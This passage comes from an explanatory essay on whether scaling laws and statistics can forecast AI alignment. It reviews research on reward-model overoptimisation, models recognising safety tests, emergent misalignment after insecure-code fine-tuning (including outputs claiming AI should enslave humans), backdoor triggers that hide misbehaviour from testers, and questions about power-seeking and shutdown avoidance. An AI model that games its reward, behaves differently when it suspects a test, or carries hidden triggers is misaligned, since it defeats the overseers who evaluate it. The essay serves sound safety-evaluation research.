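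These forecasts also concern what a model can do when a tester asks. Two models with the same score on a programming test could differ in whether they would write malicious code for a stranger or insert it unasked. Even perfect forecasts of ability would not predict this difference, which could be forecast only if the propensity to do such things follows laws of its own.

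## Laws fitted to safety-relevant behaviour itself

Researchers have fitted laws to several quantities that are closer to alignment than loss or test scores are. These include how far a developer can push a model towards a learned reward before the results get worse, what share of a model's errors is consistent, and how well a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. Such a law would help to judge alignment only if its quantity is a fair proxy for alignment, it holds for cases not used to fit it, and it still holds when the training method changes. No law so far clearly meets all three conditions.

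### Optimising a learned reward

Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a chatbot can raise its score in ways that people don't like. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the size of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model for a high score from a small reward model and recorded the large model's score, which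 they treated as the true reward.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training program changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Both methods move the answers away from what the original model would have written. The KL divergence measures this shift and is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000. It behaves like the square of a distance, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, $d$. Measured from the original model's average, the true reward follows

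$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. At the peak of the best-of-$n$ curve the slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would give only two-thirds of the peak reward, and beyond about 24 million the chosen answers would be worse than the original model's average. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak.

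Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for example, the reward model may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra words no longer help. They link $\beta$, which shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, to this kind of failure. Simple random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the learned score were the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, half of every gain in the score would be real and the true reward would keep rising.

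Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they then checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$. In terms of $d$, this is an extension from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test was fair but not very demanding. The coefficients had no clean relation to the amount of preference data. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar effect, so nobody can use $d$ to compare the two methods.

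*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed the general shape for methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, the formula for reinforcement learning had half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

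The role of the preference data became clearer in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. To derive this, they treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Picking it uses a KL divergence of roughly $\log m$, so a budget of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons also set a limit. They involve at most $2M$ different answers and carry no information about any others, so the gain cannot be much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. This second limit grows very slowly, from about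 $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons to $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak reward. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. In practice, a developer should let $K$ grow only as fast as $\log M$. The formula levels off where the curves of 2022 turn down, because it gives the most that anyone could gain from the data, not the result of optimising too far.

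These laws have the best record in this area at predicting data they were not fitted to. The rise and fall also appears with a different training method, although the formula and its coefficients change. The weak point is the proxy, because every experiment measures the gap between one model's judgements and another's, and the gap between human judgements and what people really intend may be larger. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws could fail for a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, which the models they tested were too weak to try.

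### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When an AI system does something its developers didn't intend, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or its behaviour may follow no stable goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between the two. They ran a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

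The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and the variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error. It is zero if the model always makes the same mistake and one if its results are right on average but scattered.

For programming tasks, they scored each automatic check of the code as one if it passed and zero if it failed. A check that passes in a fraction $q$ of the runs has an error of $1-q$, a squared bias of $(1-q)^2$ and a variance of $q(1-q)$:

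| Runs that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single check, error-incoherence is therefore the pass rate. Over many checks, it is roughly the chance that a failed check would pass on a fresh attempt. A model that always fails for lack of skill gets the same score as one that always fails because it pursues a different goal.

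The programming tasks were 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. The other tests included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, and questions about a model's own attitudes to matters such as self-preservation. The frontier models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. Hägele and colleagues used the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, to study the effect of size. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question.

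Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question had clearly more incoherent errors, although their accuracy was similar.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly for hard ones.

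The result was cleaner in a toy experiment, where transformers learned to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Their prediction loss followed a power law in model size, and bias fell much faster than variance. If this continued, variance would eventually account for nearly all of the error, even as it kept shrinking. For example, if squared bias and variance start out equal, and a larger model cuts squared bias tenfold and variance threefold, incoherence rises from 50 to 77 per cent while the total error falls by 78 per cent.

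Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and did not change the bias, as statistics predicts. Averaging is of little use when an agent takes an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to prevent developers from rewarding the wrong thing in training.

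In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM argued that the conclusion doesn't follow. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has extremely incoherent errors, but he saw no reason to think that it would not coherently pursue goals contrary to his own. He added that a rock is very coherent by the same definition. In the comments, members of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment, and they revised their blog post. But they stood by the approach because scaling laws have often extended from toy systems to large models, and because they trust such measurements more than thought experiments.

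Inconsistent results for size weaken this defence. One team member pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings: the toy experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Results for the third, actual language models, were mixed.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumes models don't deceive their testers. The team replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. This is true only if the measurements include the situations in which the model misbehaves, because a model that answers correctly whenever it suspects a test adds neither bias nor variance to the results.

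The trend with longer reasoning is better supported, because it appeared in models from several developers with different training methods. Its cause is less clear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it might come from the questions themselves. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the listed answers, while a long chain could justify any of them, so longer attempts would scatter more whichever model made them. To test whether the length of the reasoning is itself the cause, an experimenter could vary it on the same question instead of relying on natural variation. Hägele and colleagues did raise the amount of reasoning models could use, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So it is unlikely that longer reasoning always causes more scattered errors.

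### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can recognise them and behave better than usual. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that the ability to recognise tests follows a power law in model size. They reported results for 15 open models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but named only ten models from those families.

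They examined the models' internal activity rather than asking the models questions. For each layer, they took the average activity on prompts that suggest a test and subtracted the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, which they used as a linear probe. They then checked how well the probe separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 means that the probe doesn't separate them. In each model's best layer, AUROC tended to be further from 0.5 the larger the model was.

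Chaudhary and colleagues say the law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, but this goes far beyond the evidence. The distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually break down. Larger models also have more layers, which makes a high score in the best layer more likely by chance. The most serious problem is that the paper left the Qwen family out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and possible contamination of Qwen's training data. The appendix shows that awareness in Qwen models did not rise with size as expected.

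Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test on 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. He also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. The results for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 were:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
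|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |

With 400 prompts, chance can easily shift an AUROC by 0.025, so some of the variation in Qwen may be noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is much too large to be noise. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. The best layer was near the end of the network in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but much earlier in the largest ones. He cautiously suggests that large models may recognise a test from the prompt as a whole.

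This is a workshop paper by one researcher, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters, so awareness could still rise reliably at larger sizes. But the claim of a universal power law failed its first test on other families. The probe is also a doubtful proxy. It scored 0.873 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the highest of any model, though that model's own answers were close to guesswork. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a model that recognises a test might not behave any differently. Neither paper measured how much behaviour changes when a model believes that nobody is testing it, which is what matters for safety.

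### Sudden misalignment in fine-tuning

A smooth law is of little help if the behaviour changes abruptly. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found such a change when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without telling the user. The model learned to do the same, but its answers in conversations unrelated to code also included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans.

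The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

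In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had asked for for a computer security class. The same kind of code had different effects depending on the reason for writing it, so the proportion of insecure code in the data doesn't determine whether the model becomes misaligned. Any law for this effect would need a measure of what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, and nobody yet knows how to get one in advance.

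Physicists describe abrupt changes with an order parameter, a quantity that is near zero on one side of a transition and clearly not zero on the other. For iron it is the magnetisation, which disappears above 770 °C. In 2025, Arnold and Lörch applied this idea to fine-tuning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that they found behaviour changes well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning.

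The same paper describes a related result by Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models of several families and sizes with a very small adjustment to the weights. The direction that produces misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. This transition appeared in the weights as well as in the behaviour, so it can't be just a product of how researchers score the answers, as some sudden jumps in ability seem to be.

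An order parameter based on misaligned answers measures alignment more directly than a reward score or a probe, and it has revealed similar transitions in different models. But so far it only locates a transition in a training run that someone is already observing. It can't predict from a dataset whether a transition will happen, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) says that the field still needs a science that can make such predictions. To use a peak in the gradient norm as a warning, a developer would also need to know how often such peaks occur in harmless fine-tuning.

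An order parameter can also miss misalignment that is already there. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and the models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. If the trigger is rare, a tester who doesn't know it would almost certainly measure a misalignment rate of zero.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

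A developer could fit laws to scores on existing safety benchmarks instead of looking for new quantities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such scores measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined them using principal component analysis, as Ruan and colleagues did. Their capabilities score is the first component, which accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation.

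They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences came out as follows:

| Alignment measure | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. MT-Bench, in which language models grade conversations, therefore correlates with general ability at least as strongly as most ability benchmarks correlate with one another. This is understandable, since people prefer competent answers. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

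The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer apply, but the point about aggregate laws doesn't depend on them. A developer could probably forecast a new model's MT-Bench ranking fairly well from its training computation, and the forecast might hold for new models and new training methods. The developer would still learn little about the model's alignment that wasn't already clear from its ability.

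Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with ability does not make a benchmark good, because the results of a coin toss would also be unrelated to ability. They recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation, since intuition did not reliably identify which benchmarks were independent of ability. If a benchmark measures something separate from ability, training computation alone will probably not predict its scores well. A developer would have to look for the cause of the scores in the training data or the reward, as the experiments with insecure code suggest.

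## From averages to one particular system

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge one network, from one training run, that will receive inputs nobody has tested. A law about averages is not enough for this, because another run of the same training might have produced a network that behaves differently, and this network might behave differently on inputs too rare to affect the average.

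### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small final layer, which turns BERT's output into a classification.

On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the 9,815 examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526.

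The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch networks that take shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence that uses only its words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the worst copy got 0.0 per cent right and the best got 66.2 per cent, where guessing would get 50.

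The copies behaved fairly similarly on five of the six main categories in HANS, and nearly all of the variation came from sentences where this shortcut fails. We would expect roughly this pattern if the training data had determined most of the copies' behaviour but not how they handle these sentences.

The small differences on the standard test are almost no help in identifying which copies take the shortcut, or even which are better at the task. Two copies disagreed on about 680 examples. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either copy, their scores would typically differ by $\sqrt{680}/9815$, or about 0.27 percentage points, and the best and worst of 100 copies would be about a point apart, compared with the actual gap of 1.2 points.

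*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a different task. For the smaller size, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation in real quality was only 0.21 points. The rest of the variation came from chance in which examples the test contained. The 15 per cent of runs that did best on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another, so a developer who picks the best-scoring run may be picking one that was mostly lucky. For the larger size, though, the standard deviation was 2.24 points in scores and an estimated 2.08 points in real quality, so differences between runs are not always noise.

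McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract training equally. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the copies that took the shortcut and those that handled the syntax better lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. A path of low loss connects networks within a basin, but any path between the basins must pass through higher loss.

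This is encouraging for the search for better aggregate quantities, because the height of the ridge between two networks is a single number and it separated copies that the test score could not. But it only sorts networks into groups. Someone still has to find out which group takes the shortcut, and in this case the researchers already had a test for that.

BERT is tiny by current standards, so we can't assume that the figure of 66.2 per cent applies to today's models. The experiment is still useful because few groups can afford to train a large model 100 times.

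### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. The small network that Nanda and colleagues explained adds numbers on a clock face by adding their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that other networks trained on this task average the positions of the two numbers instead. For example, the point halfway between 8 and 6 on an ordinary clock lies in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock, the correct answer to 8 + 6.

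This second method, which the researchers call the Pizza algorithm, has a weak spot. If the two numbers have angles $x$ and $y$, the horizontal position of the halfway point is

$$\tfrac12(\cos x + \cos y) = \cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{x+y}{2},$$

and the vertical position has the same first factor. That factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, so the halfway point is the centre and has no direction. A network can get round this by using several clock faces with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are opposite on one face need not be opposite on another.

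Small changes in a network's width or in how strongly it uses attention can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. So even for a task this simple, we can't infer how a network adds from the fact that it adds correctly.

Whether these count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* examined one of the original Pizza networks and found that its neurons look almost identical to simpler neurons once the inputs are suitably reordered. It argues that both kinds of network combine several approximate clues about the answer in the same way.

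The example is also less worrying for safety than BERT, because a tester can try all 12,769 possible sums on a 113-hour clock. If a network gets every one right, its method doesn't matter. Differences in method matter when there are far more possible inputs than anyone can test, as there are for a language model.

### Abilities that depend on the random seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared abilities across many training runs. They trained small transformers of various sizes with hundreds of random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

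At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded at the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs 5 per cent. If the share of successes rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the average score rises from 39 to 56 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one network at each size could see either steady improvement or an abrupt leap, depending on the seeds.

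This bears on the dispute about whether sudden abilities are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the two groups remained. They also found a real threshold, because single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. But this threshold was at a much smaller size than that at which most runs succeeded.

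To test language models without doing dozens of full training runs, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced their last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained them further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10 per cent of the data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, which is the score expected from guessing. All the larger models scored roughly 25 per cent or more.

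This is weaker evidence than full training runs would be, because all 80 models shared most of their initial weights. The groups also differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability. Still, the result shows that an average can be accurate without describing any of the networks, as in the example above, where no network scores close to 56 per cent.

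If a harmful disposition behaved like this, a law for its average frequency would predict the share of bad training runs. A developer could use the law to choose a training method, but would have to test a finished model to find out whether it came from a bad run.

### One query in a billion

The other gap is between the average input and the rare one. The rare fault described earlier raised the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million. If a model misbehaves on only one input in a billion, and the loss there also rises by 10 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00000001 nats.

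If the loss on individual inputs has a standard deviation of 3 nats, measuring the average loss to a precision of $10^{-8}$ nats takes about $(3/10^{-8})^2$, or nearly $10^{17}$, inputs. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 60,000 times fewer.

Yet a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce this misbehaviour once a day on average. The chance of at least one case on any day is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63 per cent. Ordinary testing is little help, since ruling out a failure rate this high with any confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure.

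Rare behaviour can still follow laws. Insurers use extreme-value theory to price cover for floods worse than any on record, and engineers use it to design sea walls that can withstand them. The theory describes the largest of many values, much as the bell curve describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the draws measure.

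### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this theory to language models. A model's answer to a fixed query is partly random, so a query that gets a refusal a thousand times in a row may still have some small probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer. They call $p$ the query's elicitation probability. It is much more informative than a single answer, because two queries that both failed to produce harm can have very different values of $p$.

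They convert $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three types in the theory. For high scores, the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is then approximately

$$S(\psi) = e^{\,b-c\psi},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are constants and $c$ is positive. Among $n$ queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share $1/n$ of all queries exceed. Setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ gives $\psi = (\log n + b)/c$, and converting back to a probability gives

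$$-\log p_{\max} = e^{-b/c}\, n^{-1/c}.$$

This is a power law in the number of queries. To use it, Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line. Suppose that the worst of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The value of $-\log p_{\max}$ has then fallen by a third, and it should fall by another third with every further factor of ten:

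| Queries | $-\log p_{\max}$ | Chance that the worst query produces harm | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who ran only the 1,000 test queries, once each, would almost certainly see no harmful answer at all.

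Harm can also accumulate without any particularly bad query. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39 per cent. The researchers also forecast this overall risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold.

Their main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve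 to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, and the simpler method did so 72 per cent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's success rate were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that query would succeed more than half the time.

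Another experiment dealt more directly with alignment. Developers often give a model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that assign it a role such as a health assistant. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being shut down and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The researchers note that answers to such questions may not reflect how a model would act in more open-ended situations.

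These results seriously challenge the claim that laws about averages can't predict rare behaviour. The law applies to one particular model, so nobody has to assume that this model resembles others from the same training. However, the largest forecasts covered only three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. The researchers expect the line to continue, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries.

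*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query with less computation, then applies extreme-value theory to unseen queries. If a share $q$ of queries has a risk above some threshold, the chance that $n$ queries include at least one of them is $1-(1-q)^n$. If one query in ten million is above the threshold, that chance is 63 per cent after ten million queries.

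### Estimating what nobody has sampled

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has taken a different approach. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask for an estimate of

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[C(M(x)) = 1\bigr],$$

where $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and $C$ is a formal test that equals 1 if the output is of the unwanted kind. They call the problem low-probability estimation. If the probability is well above $1/n$, a tester can simply draw $n$ inputs and count. If it is far below $1/n$, the count is almost always zero, and the tester can't tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

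This version of the problem is deliberately narrow. The model always outputs its most probable next token, and the unwanted behaviour is outputting one particular token. This makes the question exact, but a lie or an unauthorised action usually takes many tokens, and nobody has a formal test for either.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same kind of problem for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose one input in ten brings the model past a first level of closeness to the unwanted output, one in ten of those passes the next level, and so on for nine levels. The final probability is then $10^{-9}$. If 1,000 samples are enough to estimate each step, 9,000 samples can estimate a probability that would take billions to estimate directly. The hard part is drawing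 fair samples from the inputs that have passed each level, which become harder to find at every step.

The same paper proposes a new way to score the estimates. An ordinary error measure barely distinguishes $10^{-5}$ from $10^{-9}$, because both are close to zero. But at a billion queries a day, the first would mean 10,000 failures a day and the second would mean one. Underestimates can hide real failures, and overestimates waste auditors' effort.

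All of this depends on knowing the distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that queries come from the same distribution in testing and after release, and they don't test what happens when that distribution changes. Wu and Hilton assume that someone can write the distribution down. A beta test or a record of past use may give a reasonable approximation for ordinary customers, but it is less likely to for attackers, who study the model's answers and adjust their queries until something works.

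The secret phrase of ten random tokens shows how much this assumption matters. The phrase is so unlikely to turn up by chance that an estimator could correctly predict that the behaviour it triggers will never occur. But once somebody posts the phrase online, thousands of people might type it on the same day.

The extreme-value method also has a problem with triggers, because it assumes that the worst queries in a small sample lie on the same smooth tail as the worst queries in a large one. Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave normally until a trigger appears, and even the riskiest ordinary queries may not reveal how such a model behaves when triggered.

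### Disorder and hidden order

Physicists mostly ignore similar gaps because they assume the bottle of gas in front of them is typical, meaning it behaves like almost any other with the same energy and volume.

In his 1948 essay *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver described where this assumption works. A few billiard balls on a table are a simple problem that can be solved with the laws of motion. With millions of balls moving at random, nobody can follow a single one, but averages such as the number of collisions with a rail per second are easy to predict. Weaver called this disorganised complexity. He contrasted it with organised complexity, where a moderate or large number of parts depend on one another in a definite way, as in a living organism or an economy. He thought averages were not enough for such problems and hoped computers would help.

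Two systems with the same number of parts can have different kinds of complexity. Weaver imagined lining up the balls parallel to one rail and setting them all moving in the same direction, at right angles to the line. They would bounce back and forth between two rails, never hitting each other or the other two rails. The number of balls and their total energy could be the same as in the random case, but a prediction based on averages would be wrong.

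The physicist Erwin Hahn found a real system of this kind in 1950. The nuclei of some atoms behave like tiny magnets, and in a magnetic field they rotate. A pulse of radio waves can make them rotate in step, which produces a measurable signal. The field is never perfectly even, so some nuclei rotate slightly faster than others. They soon point in all directions, their contributions cancel, and the signal disappears. Anyone who then measured the total magnetisation at right angles to the field would find none and might conclude that the sample was disordered.

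Hahn applied another pulse, and after a delay the signal came back. A later version of the experiment makes the reason easy to see. Suppose that nucleus $j$ gains an angle $\omega_j$ per second compared with the average. After a time $\tau$ its angle is $\omega_j\tau$. A pulse then reverses every angle, to $-\omega_j\tau$. After the same time again, the angle is

$$-\omega_j\tau + \omega_j\tau = 0,$$

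whatever $\omega_j$ is. All the nuclei are back in step and produce an echo, like runners who turn round at a whistle and reach the starting line together.

A sample can have the same total magnetisation as a disordered one and still respond entirely differently to a pulse, because there is still order in the relations between its individual nuclei. An average leaves out those relations. A sceptic could argue that a trained network is more like Hahn's sample than like a gas, and that a trigger acts like the second pulse.

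The comparison also supports the other side, because the echo is itself an aggregate quantity: Hahn measured the total signal from an enormous number of nuclei. He found the hidden order by applying the right disturbance and measuring the average response. Susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to a small change in the data, rest on a similar idea. But Hahn had prepared the sample with a pulse and knew what kind of order might be there. A developer who suspects a hidden disposition may not know which disturbance to try.

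### Does training select unusual networks?

In one sense, training obviously produces an atypical network. Almost every setting of the weights produces gibberish, and training searches for one of the very rare settings that predict text well. It adjusts each weight to suit the others, which is much closer to Weaver's organised complexity than to his disorganised complexity. On this view, assuming that a trained network is typical is like assuming that carefully lined-up balls are typical.

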